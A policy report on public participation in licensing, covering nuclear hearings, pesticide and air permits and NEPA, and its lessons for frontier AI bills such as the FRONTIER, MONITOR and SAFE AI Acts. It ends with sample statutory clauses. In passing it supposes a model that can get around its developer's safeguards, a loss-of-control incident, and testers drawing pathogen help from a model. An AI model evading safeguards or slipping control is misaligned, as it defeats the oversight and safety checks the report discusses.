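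Publishing test results could also help people misuse AI, which is mostly not a problem with pesticides. A study of how a weedkiller affects fish helps critics but is of little use to criminals, while a detailed account of how testers got a model to explain a pathogen could help someone repeat it. Section 10(g) of FIFRA bars EPA from knowingly giving a company's data to foreign or multinational pesticide producers, and people who request the data must affirm that they are not acting for one. Congress wanted to protect companies from competitors, but an AI agency could use the same method for safety, by publishing a summary for everyone and giving the full results to researchers who accept conditions.

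### The limits of a trial run

The Zoox exemption's small, reversible start would be its most attractive feature for AI. NHTSA could accept some uncertainty because it was allowing at most 5,000 vehicles over two years, knew where they were and could order them all off the road. An agency could do much the same with a model that ran only on the developer's servers by capping the number of users, requiring incident reports and reopening comment before lifting the cap. Under its new system, NHTSA does not have to reopen comment at that stage.

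The cap would need to measure something other than copies, because a single AI model can serve millions of people within days, while a factory takes time to build 2,500 vehicles. A condition like Zoox's duty to stop its fleet would also be useless once people had downloaded a model's weights.

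## Does public participation change licensing decisions, and what does it cost?

Objectors seldom stop a license. They more often change its terms, usually by raising a technical point that officials can check, and they sometimes add months or years to the process. The direct cost of hearings is small compared with the cost of a reactor, but a long delay can be very expensive. Researchers have much better figures on how long reviews take than on whether public participation improves the decisions.

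### How often challengers get a reactor hearing

In the last 20 years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted hearing requests in 60% of the proceedings in which someone filed one. A single admissible contention is enough to get a hearing, but the agency rejects most contentions, and parties resolve many of the admitted ones before any evidentiary hearing.

How often people object depends on the type of application. Nearly all the applications for early site permits and combined licenses for large reactors drew a hearing request. Many license renewals also draw one, but people rarely challenge amendments. The NRC held evidentiary hearings on four of the eight combined licenses it granted for large reactors. These eight cases can't show how often a challenge leads to a refusal, because all of them ended in a license.

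Refusals are rare and don't always last. In January 1984 a Licensing Board refused an operating license for the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the company's checks on construction work. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence about the company's reinspection of that work, and the Licensing Board approved the plant that October. The challenge delayed the license and put the reinspection under closer scrutiny.

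Opponents stopped a uranium enrichment plant planned near Homer, Louisiana. In 1997 a board denied the license because NRC staff had not properly investigated whether racial discrimination influenced the choice of site. The commissioners rejected that reasoning in April 1998 but still required more study of the plant's effects on two nearby Black communities. The company withdrew its application later that month, seven years after filing it, and eventually built a plant in New Mexico.

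### Changes that don't count as wins

A challenger can lose and still change how a plant operates. In 2005, citizens' groups opposed a license renewal for the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, arguing that the owner had no adequate plan to measure corrosion in the steel shell around the reactor. After an NRC board agreed to hear their objection, the owner promised regular ultrasonic measurements, and the board dismissed the objection as moot. The groups then argued that the measurements would be too infrequent. They got a hearing on that point and lost, and the NRC renewed the license.

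A count of wins and losses would list Oyster Creek as a defeat for the groups, although the owner had agreed to much of what they originally wanted. But crediting the groups with the owner's promise could overstate their influence, because NRC staff were reviewing the same corrosion and might have obtained the same promise without them.

The Pilgrim case, which Pilgrim Watch lost after more than six years, looks more like delay without an obvious result. But the owner had to defend its accident estimates and its plan for buried pipes under questioning from technical judges at the hearings. People can disagree about whether that was worth six years, though the delay cost the owner relatively little because the reactor kept running.

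### The NRC's estimate of $51.7 million

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed faster contested hearings in March 2026, it estimated that the changes would save $51.7 million from 2026 through 2030. The present value of those savings, using 2024 as the base year, is $46.0 million at a 3% discount rate or $39.6 million at 7%.

The estimated savings would be about half as large if only half as many disputes arose. The agency assumed roughly 15 proceedings a year with a hearing request, of which five would reach the evidentiary stage. It based these figures on an expected volume of up to nine new reactor applications a year and 18 license renewal applications over the whole period.

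For each group, the agency multiplied hours per proceeding by an hourly rate and then by 15.

| Who spends the time | Hours per proceeding, old rules | Hours under the proposal | Hourly rate | Savings over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,925 | 3,300 | $459 | $21.5 million |
| Challengers | 1,950 | 1,650 | $296, rising to $328 | $2.7 million |
| NRC staff taking part in the case | 4,150 | 3,050 | $158 | $13.0 million |
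| NRC judges and staff who help decide cases and appeals | 4,700 | 3,450 | $158 | $14.8 million |

The total also subtracts about $0.3 million for writing the final rule. The hours are averages over all proceedings with a hearing request, including those where the NRC denies the request, so a case that goes to a full hearing would take more time.

Most of these hours are educated guesses. The NRC had limited data on its own staff's hours and none on those of applicants or challengers. It assumed that applicants spend about as many hours as its staff, apart from one filing duty that only the staff have, and that challengers spend half as many as applicants. It also had no informative data on its judges' hours. The hours for which it had no direct evidence account for more than four-fifths of its estimate of current spending.

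For the final rule, the NRC revised its estimate of net savings to $67.4 million, of which applicants would get $33.1 million, according to Gayed. It expects applicants to spend 3,025 hours on each proceeding, fewer than under the proposal, probably because it dropped its plan to make the parties argue more of the merits in their first filings. That plan would have added work on contentions that boards later rejected.

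Even the pre-reform system would have cost an estimated $56.7 million a year in total, or $3.8 million per proceeding, of which the applicant would have paid $1.8 million. That is a tiny share of the price of a large reactor, though it could matter to a startup that wants to build a very small one.

Delay can cost a company far more than legal fees. A company that has borrowed $5 billion at 6% interest pays $25 million in interest for every month that a finished plant stands idle. Two months of delay at one plant would therefore cost about as much as the whole industry and the NRC would save in five years under the proposal. A delay before construction costs much less, because the company has not yet spent most of the money.

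The NRC's calculation leaves out the value of this time and any harm from mistakes that a slower hearing might have caught, so it can't show whether the faster hearings are better overall.

### How much delay do hearings cause?

The evidence of delay is fairly direct for mandatory hearings in the old format, held at the end of the review. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan 2025), a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, cites a study by Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research center. The study found that these hearings had typically delayed licenses by about six months, with little benefit.

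Shorter hearing formats reduced the delay. The hearing for Hermes 1, a small test reactor designed by Kairos Power, took about four months in 2023. Its successor, Hermes 2, had a hearing based on written documents, which took 10 weeks, though the NRC had been aiming for about eight. Ten weeks still adds substantially to an 18-month review.

It is harder to say how many staff hours the mandatory hearings used. In its June 2026 policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote of "significant NRC staff and Commission resources", but the agency has estimated hours only for contested cases. The figure of 4,150 hours includes the work of arguing against an opponent, so it should not be applied to a mandatory hearing.

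Contested hearings sometimes take a year or more to resolve, according to Finan, but they were not the main reason that recent large reactors took so long to license. The combined license for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about three and a half years, a year or more longer than planned. Finan attributes the overrun largely to delays in approving the reactor's design, including new safety requirements after the Fukushima accident. Several other applications in the 2010s took six to nine years because the companies slowed down in response to the market.

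The NRC has also shortened its reviews without limiting the public's right to participate. It cut the planned review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming from 27 months to 19, mostly by having managers and outside experts do their reviews at the same time instead of one after another. This doesn't show that hearings are harmless, but an agency has other ways to speed up licensing.

Hearings can easily be blamed for too much of the delay in reactor licensing. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, and that the number of hearings with a major challenge rose from one a year to nine over the same period. But during the 1960s the agency's licensing and inspection caseload also grew sixfold while its staff grew by only half, so the wait would probably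 have become much longer even without any objections.

### Air permits and late answers from EPA

Comments on a draft air permit can change its conditions, as they did for the lime plant in River Rouge. In Southaven, comments did not reduce the size of the project. These two cases don't show how common either result is.

The results of petitions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are hard to count, even though EPA publishes its orders, because it often grants a petition on one claim and denies it on several others. Many successful claims concern monitoring, or a state's failure to explain why its monitoring was good enough. The state may then fix the permit with a better explanation, without any change in the plant's emissions. In a single grant rate, that result would count the same as a real cut in pollution. A useful count would list each claim separately, along with what the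 revised permit required.

EPA's failure to meet its 60-day deadline is easier to see. EPA took about 18 months, from April 2016 to October 2017, to answer the Sierra Club's petition about the Hunter coal plant in Utah. Environmental groups petitioned about the ExxonMobil plant in Baytown, Texas, in 2016, and EPA answered in March 2018. Both disputes went on to federal appeals courts, so they may have been harder than most and don't give a reliable average delay.

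A slow reactor hearing can delay the applicant, but a slow Title V petition mostly hurts the person who thinks the permit is illegal, because the plant can usually keep running.

### How long environmental reviews take

The best-known figures on delay come from reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). In a 2020 study of 1,276 environmental impact statements completed from 2010 through 2018, the Council on Environmental Quality found that agencies took an average of 4.5 years from announcing a statement to making a decision. Some very slow projects pulled up the average, and the median was 3.5 years.

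The Council found that agencies spent about 58% of the review time on work before the draft came out, although critics sometimes blame public participation for the length of reviews. Another 32%, or about 17 months of a typical 4.5-year review, fell between the draft and the final statement. That period includes the public comment period, which usually lasted a month and a half to two months, and the work of answering the comments. It also includes new studies, consultation with other agencies and waiting, so 17 months is closer to an upper limit on the delay from comments than an estimate of it.

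Most NEPA reviews never lead to a lawsuit. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), John Ruple and Kayla Race examined 1,499 federal court decisions and estimated that people sued over about one NEPA decision in 450. Lawsuits are much more common for major projects. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford studied 355 large energy and transportation projects whose impact statements were finished between 2010 and 2018, and found lawsuits over 28% of them, including almost two-thirds of the solar projects. The two studies are compatible because most NEPA decisions concern small projects that nobody is likely to challenge.

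Opponents who sue usually lose. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) covered 387 appeals court cases from 2013 through 2022, and agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the permit or review and the end of the appeal. Some projects went ahead in the meantime, so the legal uncertainty lasted that long but did not necessarily delay construction by as much. The new permitting law's 150-day limit on filing suit should shorten that period.

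The institute takes the 80% as a sign that many suits delay projects without improving them. That suspicion is reasonable, but win rates are weak evidence for it. People who expect to lose tend not to sue, and agencies with a poor case tend to fix the problem or settle, so the cases that reach a final judgment are not a representative sample of all reviews. An agency may also win partly because fear of a lawsuit led it to write a better study.

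### Did comments improve the projects?

In a 2016 study of NEPA's substantive effects, John Ruple and Mark Capone compared oil and gas projects in the Mountain West as first proposed with the versions that agencies finally approved. The approved versions generally had smaller predicted environmental effects.

This is some of the better evidence that the process changes projects. It can't show how much of the change was due to the public, because the agency's own scientists, other agencies and the company also had chances to change the project. The effects were also the agency's predictions, not measurements taken after drilling began.

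Thomas Beierle's *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002) drew on 239 published case studies of public involvement in environmental decisions. Most contained evidence that participants had improved the decision, for example by adding information or ideas. The main weakness of this evidence is that scholars tend to write up cases in which something interesting happened. Many of the cases also involved long discussions between officials and a selected group, which is very different from sending a letter during a 30-day comment period.

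### Why contested projects are a poor comparison

People are more likely to object to a project that is large, new or badly planned, and such a project would take longer to approve even without objections. Comparing contested projects with uncontested ones therefore doesn't isolate the effect of participation.

Suppose uncontested reactor reviews take 18 months on average and contested ones take 30. If the contested reactors had unfamiliar designs that would have needed 26 months even without a challenge, the hearings account for only four months of the 12-month difference.

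The same problem can hide the benefits of hearings. If opponents seek hearings on the riskiest projects, those projects may still have more accidents than others, even if the hearings made them safer.

The effect of participation is also hard to measure because applicants who expect a challenge may change their plans before filing. If a company moves a plant away from a school or runs an extra test, no one will object on that point, and the public record will show an easy approval with no comments or changes, even though the right to object affected the project. But supporters of participation could use this argument to explain away any absence of visible benefits, so it needs evidence, such as companies' internal planning documents or a comparison of applications from before and after a change in the law.

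The NRC's new hearing rule could allow such a comparison, because older cases continue under the old procedure. But the agency is changing many of its other licensing rules at about the same time, and it expects only about five evidentiary hearings a year, so it would take many years to separate the effect of the hearings from the effect of everything else. Finan suggested that the NRC publish the median number of days that applications spend in mandatory hearings, which would have been an easy first step. Records of each contention, and of any change the applicant made after it, would be more useful.

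### The case against more procedure

The most influential recent critique is *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) by Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Bagley argues that American lawyers favor new procedures almost by reflex, believing that they make agencies more legitimate and harder for industry to control. He thinks procedures often do neither and make it hard for government to act.

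Research on construction costs partly supports his concern about paralysis. In *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), the economists Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that real spending per mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Higher prices for labor and materials did not explain the rise. Its timing fit the growth of what they call "citizen voice", including environmental review and lawsuits, which led to more expensive routes and features such as noise barriers. However, people were also getting richer and may have been willing to pay for less disruptive roads, and some of the extra money bought things that residents valued.

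Delay also has a different effect in licensing than in highway building, because a licensed activity is illegal until the agency approves it. Bagley worries mainly about procedures that stop agencies from taking action, which is often action to protect the public. In licensing, delay keeps a possible danger off the market. Bagley's side can reply, with good reason, that delay also keeps out products that would replace something worse, as a late nuclear plant may mean more years of burning coal.

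Bagley also argues that procedures help well-organized interests more than the general public, and studies of rulemaking support him to some extent. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments and found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. The study did not cover licenses, where the applicant is usually a single company, but NRC estimates suggest a similar imbalance. An applicant spends about $1.8 million on a contested proceeding, by those estimates, and the challengers spend about $580,000.

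The public might not do better without the procedure. An applicant can meet agency staff throughout the review, so without a comment period or hearing, officials would still hear from the company but would hear less from everyone else. That imbalance is a stronger argument for choosing a cheaper procedure, or for helping challengers pay for experts, than for having no procedure.

In its March proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked whether it should let people with standing comment on a license and get a decision on their comments without having to draft an admissible contention. This cheaper procedure would spare volunteers the hardest part of the present process, but they could lose the chance to test the applicant's evidence at a hearing.

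### Finding errors and forcing disclosure

The strongest argument for participation is that outsiders sometimes know things that officials don't, or have a reason to look harder. Oyster Creek and River Rouge are modest examples. If Orrick is right that some nuclear hearings focus on issues that matter little to safety, better screening would be justified, because either boards are applying the NRC's materiality test too loosely or the test is too easy to meet.

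Bagley would ask whether the errors that outsiders catch are worth the time and money spent looking for them, and nobody has good enough data to answer. The value of hearings probably comes from a few rare cases. If one hearing in 200 prevented a serious accident, the other 199 would look like a waste of time, and even the successful one might, because the accident never happened. But the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution, so it can't settle how much procedure is enough.

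The prospect of a challenge also gives officials a reason to disclose their evidence and explain their decisions, because an agency that must answer comments needs to be able to show where its numbers came from. But it leads officials to write for judges rather than the public. Few of the people affected by the Utah oil railway have probably read its enormous impact statement. A short summary with the test results attached would give outsiders most of what they need, while a duty to discuss every conceivable issue mainly makes the document longer.

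### Does being heard make a decision more legitimate?

Many lawyers think people are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they have had a fair chance to speak. Bagley replies that the public judges an agency largely by whether it is competent, prompt and fair, and that slow procedures can damage its standing.

Psychologists have found that being heard can make a procedure seem fairer even when it doesn't affect the decision. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a task with a performance target. Some could comment on the target before the experimenter set it, some only afterward, when it was too late to change it, and others not at all. Students who commented afterward rated the procedure fairer than those who never commented, and those who commented beforehand rated it fairer still.

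This supports the case for hearings, but it also suggests, a little uncomfortably, that an agency could gain approval by listening politely and changing nothing. People with more at stake than students in a laboratory may be harder to satisfy. Many Southaven residents had their say and were still angry at the result.

Longstreth and colleagues fall between the two camps. They want Congress to abolish mandatory reactor hearings but warn that too much restructuring could weaken public confidence in nuclear safety, start political fights over the NRC and slow projects down. If they are right, a reform that saves a few months on each license could cause longer delays later. This is still a prediction, because the fastest of the new procedures have been in force for only a few days.

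## Would the public be heard under the frontier AI bills before Congress?

Several bills before Congress would let the federal government stop a frontier AI model, and one would require federal approval before each release. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would let anyone comment on the general rules for developers, but would give outsiders no say on a particular model. Outsiders could read the developer's safety report, which might not appear until the day of release.

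Stronger proposals followed in November and December. The comparison below uses full bill text only for the July FRONTIER Act. For the others it relies on summaries, which describe a bill's main powers but may omit a comment or hearing clause.

### Government reviews without a licensing law

The government already tests some models before release. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and the parties have since renegotiated them.

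President Trump then signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces the order to Anthropic's development of its Mythos model.

A voluntary review involves no license application for an outsider to oppose. But the reviews may work much like licensing in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, developers already wait for something close to permission, and no licensing statute requires the government to announce the request or explain its answer. Outsiders may therefore be unable to ask to be heard, because they may not know that a review is happening.

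Making pre-release reviews mandatory would not necessarily help a member of the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Under a framework like this, a 30-day comment period would take up some of the evaluators' limited time, and even a persuasive comment could not stop the release.

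### A safety report on release day

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require a developer to get approval for a model. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on July 23. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

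Under section 4(d), a developer must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, the results of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and how much third parties helped with them. This is useful evidence, and the developer may not knowingly misstate it, but the developer could publish the report and release the model at the same time. By contrast, section 165 of the Clean Air Act requires the analysis of local air to be available by the time of the public hearing.

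The report must also give people a way to contact the developer. A biologist who spotted a mistake in the safety tests could write to the developer, but the bill does not require it to reply, delay the release or pass her message to the government.

She might not see the report even on release day. If a developer deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons, it may send the report to the Commerce Department and publish it later. The bill's definition of "deploy" also excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The bill doesn't cap the number of evaluators, so a company could try to describe a large preview as an evaluation, much as xAI called its Southaven turbines temporary.

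The developer first decides what to redact from the release report, and may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its methods of preventing risk. It must describe and justify each redaction and send the government a complete copy. But section 4 gives readers no way to contest a redaction that merely hides an embarrassing result.

### Private verifiers

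The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to assess how a company manages catastrophic risk. This requirement would apply to companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

The bill defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. To decide whether a model meets that standard, the verifier would have to assess technical evidence and also judge how much danger people should accept in return for benefits such as faster medical research. The public has an obvious interest in that last question, but the bill does not require the verifier to consult anyone about it.

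The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) gives outsiders few protections, and those would probably not apply to a private verifier because it is not a federal agency. Letting a verifier decide could therefore leave outsiders with fewer rights than they would have under a licensing statute with no provisions on public hearings or comment.

The verifier's reports would often arrive too late to inform debate about a release. The verifier must issue a report at least every six months, and the company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the verifier finished a report the day before a new model came out, the public could wait about seven months for an independent assessment that covered it.

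A more serious gap arises when a verifier changes its mind. Suppose it reports in January that a company's safeguards are acceptable, but learns in March that a model can get around them. It must send a supplemental report to the company and the Commerce Department within seven days of deciding that its earlier finding no longer holds. But the publication clause covers only the regular reports, so people could go on reading the January finding for months after the verifier had abandoned it.

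State attorneys general could opt in to receive both kinds of report. If they thought a redaction in a regular report was too broad, they could ask the Commerce Department to review it, and the department would have 30 days to decide. Members of the public could not make that request, but they could ask their state's attorney general to make it. The bill would also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act the assessment reports and supporting materials that the department received under this part, so the public would probably get only the redacted copies.

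### Comment on the rules

Section 3(a) of the House text requires the agency to follow the APA's rulemaking section (553) for every regulation it issues under the bill. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, calls this "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". The agency would have 180 days to issue regulations on developers' safety frameworks, on licensing verifiers and on which changes to a model count as substantial.

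A commenter on these rules could argue, for instance, that letting a model operate computers unsupervised should always count as a substantial modification, so that the developer has to publish a new report. If the agency agreed, the requirement would apply to every later model. She could also ask for stricter minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments.

But she would have to make these arguments before most of the models existed. Evidence that a general rule works badly for one new model would come too late for that comment period, and the bill creates no comment period on the model itself.

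The agency would not have to take comment on individual verifiers either. To license one, it must find that every part of the verifier's plan is adequate, including its tests and methods. That decision would be an informal adjudication. The bill calls for procedures to form expert panels that can advise on these licenses, but it does not require the agency to publish the plans. An outsider could comment on the minimum requirements for assessments but might never see the tests that a verifier planned to run on real models.

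Commenters would also have limited influence over which models the law covers, because the agency may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the agency could not use its power to adjust the threshold to cover them, whatever commenters said.

### Orders to stop a model

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have 10 days after receiving the order to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide.

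The developer would have fairly strong protections at this hearing. It would get the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The hearing would probably be informal, because the bill does not call for a decision "on the record" and limits courts to deciding whether a final order was arbitrary or unlawful.

Nobody else could demand a hearing, though the Secretary could choose to listen to others. These might include a hospital that used the model to read scans and wanted to explain how a sudden shutdown would affect its patients, or a researcher who had found the danger and wanted to argue that the restriction was too weak.

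The same is true when the Secretary lifts an order. The developer may apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary would publish a decision to lift it, but people who thought the model was still dangerous would have no right to object beforehand.

The bill does require the Secretary to publish final orders, which must include a written statement of the facts and reasons. It also requires publication when the Secretary renews an order, which can happen every 90 days. The Secretary may redact these publications too. The bill does not require publication of provisional orders, but the Secretary would have to send them to Congress within three days.

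These rules could make government decisions more open than they are now. Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ignore an informal demand to hold back a model on that ground. To keep a restriction in place for more than a few weeks, the government would have to issue a final order and publish its reasons.

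The public would learn much less about a decision not to act. The bill would let anyone confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. The agency must review reports from developers, but only "may review" those from the public. A dangerous ability that a researcher discovered before it caused harm might not count as an incident.

She could still write to the Secretary and ask for an emergency order. If the Secretary refused, she would usually get brief reasons under section 555(e) of the APA, provided she counted as an interested person. Suing over the refusal would be hard because courts rarely review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. The bill also leaves penalties against developers to the federal and state attorneys general, so she could not bring a citizen suit like the NAACP's case against xAI.

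### The newer proposals

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The public would have a right to comment on an approval only if the Act, or a regulation under it, created one.

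The MONITOR Act would also rely on independent verification organizations. The Freedom of Information Act applies to agency records, so the public might be unable to use it to obtain documents that stayed with a private verifier, even without a special exemption. The agency might have only a short conclusion in its own files.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released the discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The public could normally comment on the standards if the government set them by regulation, but the APA would give the public no right to comment when the Secretary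 decided whether to block a particular model.

Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let CAISI require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could avoid a comment period by setting limits in separate orders to each company instead of in one regulation for the industry, though the combined effect might be much the same.

When the sponsors released an outline in November, they promised more transparency, strong government oversight and "due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Developers facing penalties would have the clearest claim to due process, and it is unclear from the phrase whether anyone else would be heard. Beyer invited feedback on the draft, so people can still ask for a public comment clause before the bill's text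 is final.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps the private verifiers and, like the other two, would let the government block dangerous models. It would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, and its sponsors may have changed any of the July provisions on publication, comment and hearings.

None of the three newer proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could try to add a public hearing if Congress did not. The July bill, by contrast, would have barred states from requiring developers to get approval to release a model, so a state could not have created its own licensing hearings. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, released in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported.

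A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to join a federal testing program before deploying their most advanced models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, though he was not endorsing this bill. Publication before release would be better for outsiders than the July FRONTIER Act's same-day report, but outsiders would still need someone with a duty to consider their response.

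| Proposal | Power over a model | Comment on general rules | Outsiders' rights before a decision on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reviews in 2026 | No licensing statute requires approval | No licensing statute under which to make rules | None from a licensing statute |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No approval needed, but the Commerce Secretary can issue emergency orders | Yes, under section 553 | A redacted safety report by release day in most cases, with no comment period or hearing |
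| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government can block dangerous models | Text not consulted | Text not consulted |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Text not consulted | Text not consulted |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary can block release | Text not consulted | Text not consulted |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers must join a testing program before deployment | Text not consulted | Text not consulted |

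If a bill does not provide for public participation, the APA would normally let the public comment on general rules. But in a decision about a single model, it would give an interested person only a chance to approach a responsible official and, if the agency denied her written request, a brief explanation.

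## What would a frontier AI licensing statute need to say?

The Administrative Conference already advises agencies to involve the public in adjudications, including licensing decisions, that depend heavily on general facts and could substantially affect people other than the parties (Recommendation 2025-3, printed in the Federal Register's *Adoption of Recommendations*, 2025). The Regulatory Review's *Promoting Public Participation in Agency Adjudication* (2025), an essay by a Conference attorney and the two scholars who studied the subject for the Conference, calls notice and comment "generally a crucial tool" for such decisions.

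The recommendation is not binding, however. It also accepts that an agency may restrict participation that would cause undue delay, breach confidentiality or involve sensitive information, and an AI agency could give all those reasons for almost any model. Congress would therefore have to put the public's rights in the statute. The sample clauses below are the author's own wording and are not taken from any bill. "Covered model" means any model that needs the agency's approval.

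### Notice, evidence and a draft finding

> Within 5 days of accepting an application, the agency shall publish a notice that names the developer, describes the model and its intended release, and invites suggestions for tests.

The pesticide law requires a similar notice for new active ingredients. Without notice, outsiders could rarely use section 555(b) in time. The invitation to suggest tests follows the Conference's advice to involve the public early, and it need not cause delay because the agency would be testing the model anyway.

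Developers would object that competitors would learn from the notice what they plan to release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shares this concern and generally keeps even the existence of a pending drug application secret unless the company has disclosed it. An AI statute could let a developer use a code name and withhold the release date. It should not let the developer hide the kind of release or the dangers that the agency is testing for, because the public would then learn as little from the notice as it does from many notices for new chemicals.

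> Before approving a covered model, the agency shall publish its draft finding, the developer's safety case and the results of every test on which the draft relies. It shall mark each redaction and state the ground for it.

This clause combines Title V's draft permit with the Clean Air Act's early release of the air analysis. It would avoid a problem with the pesticide law, under which the public comments before any analysis exists.

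A developer that expects its safety case to be published may leave out its frank doubts. Congress could reduce the resulting loss of information by requiring developers to file all their safety test results, including failures, whether or not the safety case mentions them.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A duty to publish would raise a problem under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authorization commits a crime, and can lose her job and go to prison for up to a year. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can provide that authorization only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. Officials facing a developer's lawyers would probably redact too much unless the statute itself authorized publication.

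Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) also gives companies broad protection for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), commercial information counts as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private, at least if the government has promised to do the same. The company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Many unpublished safety tests would meet that standard.

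FOIA may not adequately protect dangerous details. Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from someone outside the government, so it might not cover the agency's own account of how its testers got a model to explain a pathogen. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an exemption for personnel rules did not cover Navy data and maps about stored explosives. The agency could classify some details, but then most outside experts could not see them.

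Exemption 3 is a better solution because it protects information that another statute specifically requires an agency to withhold. A statute enacted since 2009 must cite the exemption to qualify.

> The agency shall withhold model weights, trade secrets about training methods, and details that would materially help someone cause a catastrophe. This paragraph is a withholding statute under 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3). Safety test results are not otherwise exempt from publication, and 18 U.S.C. 1905 does not bar their release. The agency shall give qualified reviewers access to withheld details under conditions that protect those details.

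FIFRA's section 10 is the closest model, and *Monsanto* would make it hard for developers who applied under these terms to claim compensation.

Critics would worry that an agency could withhold embarrassing information by calling it dangerous. The July FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general contest some redactions. An AI licensing statute could extend that right to everyone and require an official who had not worked on the application to decide within 10 days. The agency could also summarize what it withheld. For example, it could say that a model helped testers past two of the five hardest steps in making a pathogen, which would let outsiders judge how serious the problem was without explaining the steps.

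### Comments and written answers

> Any person may comment for at least 30 days after the agency publishes its draft finding and the supporting evidence.

The statute would let "any person" comment, as anyone already may on a draft air permit, so the agency would not have to decide who has an interest in a product that almost everyone may encounter. The comment period would begin only when the evidence was available.

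The main objection to a comment period is that it delays release. A month matters if a model could help companies find and fix security holes before criminals exploit them. But the agency could allow a revocable preview for a capped number of users during the comment period, following the example of the Zoox exemption. Some of those users should be independent researchers, who could then comment on the model's behavior as well as the developer's description of it.

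> The agency shall publish with its decision an answer to every significant comment. A comment is significant if it makes a specific point that, if correct, could change the decision or its conditions.

Section 307(d) of the Clean Air Act imposes a similar duty on the Environmental Protection Agency for many of its rules. For ordinary rules, courts require agencies to show that they considered and answered comments raising significant issues (ACUS, *Adoption of Recommendations*, 2021). After *LTV*, courts are unlikely to create such a duty for informal licensing decisions, so Congress would have to impose one.

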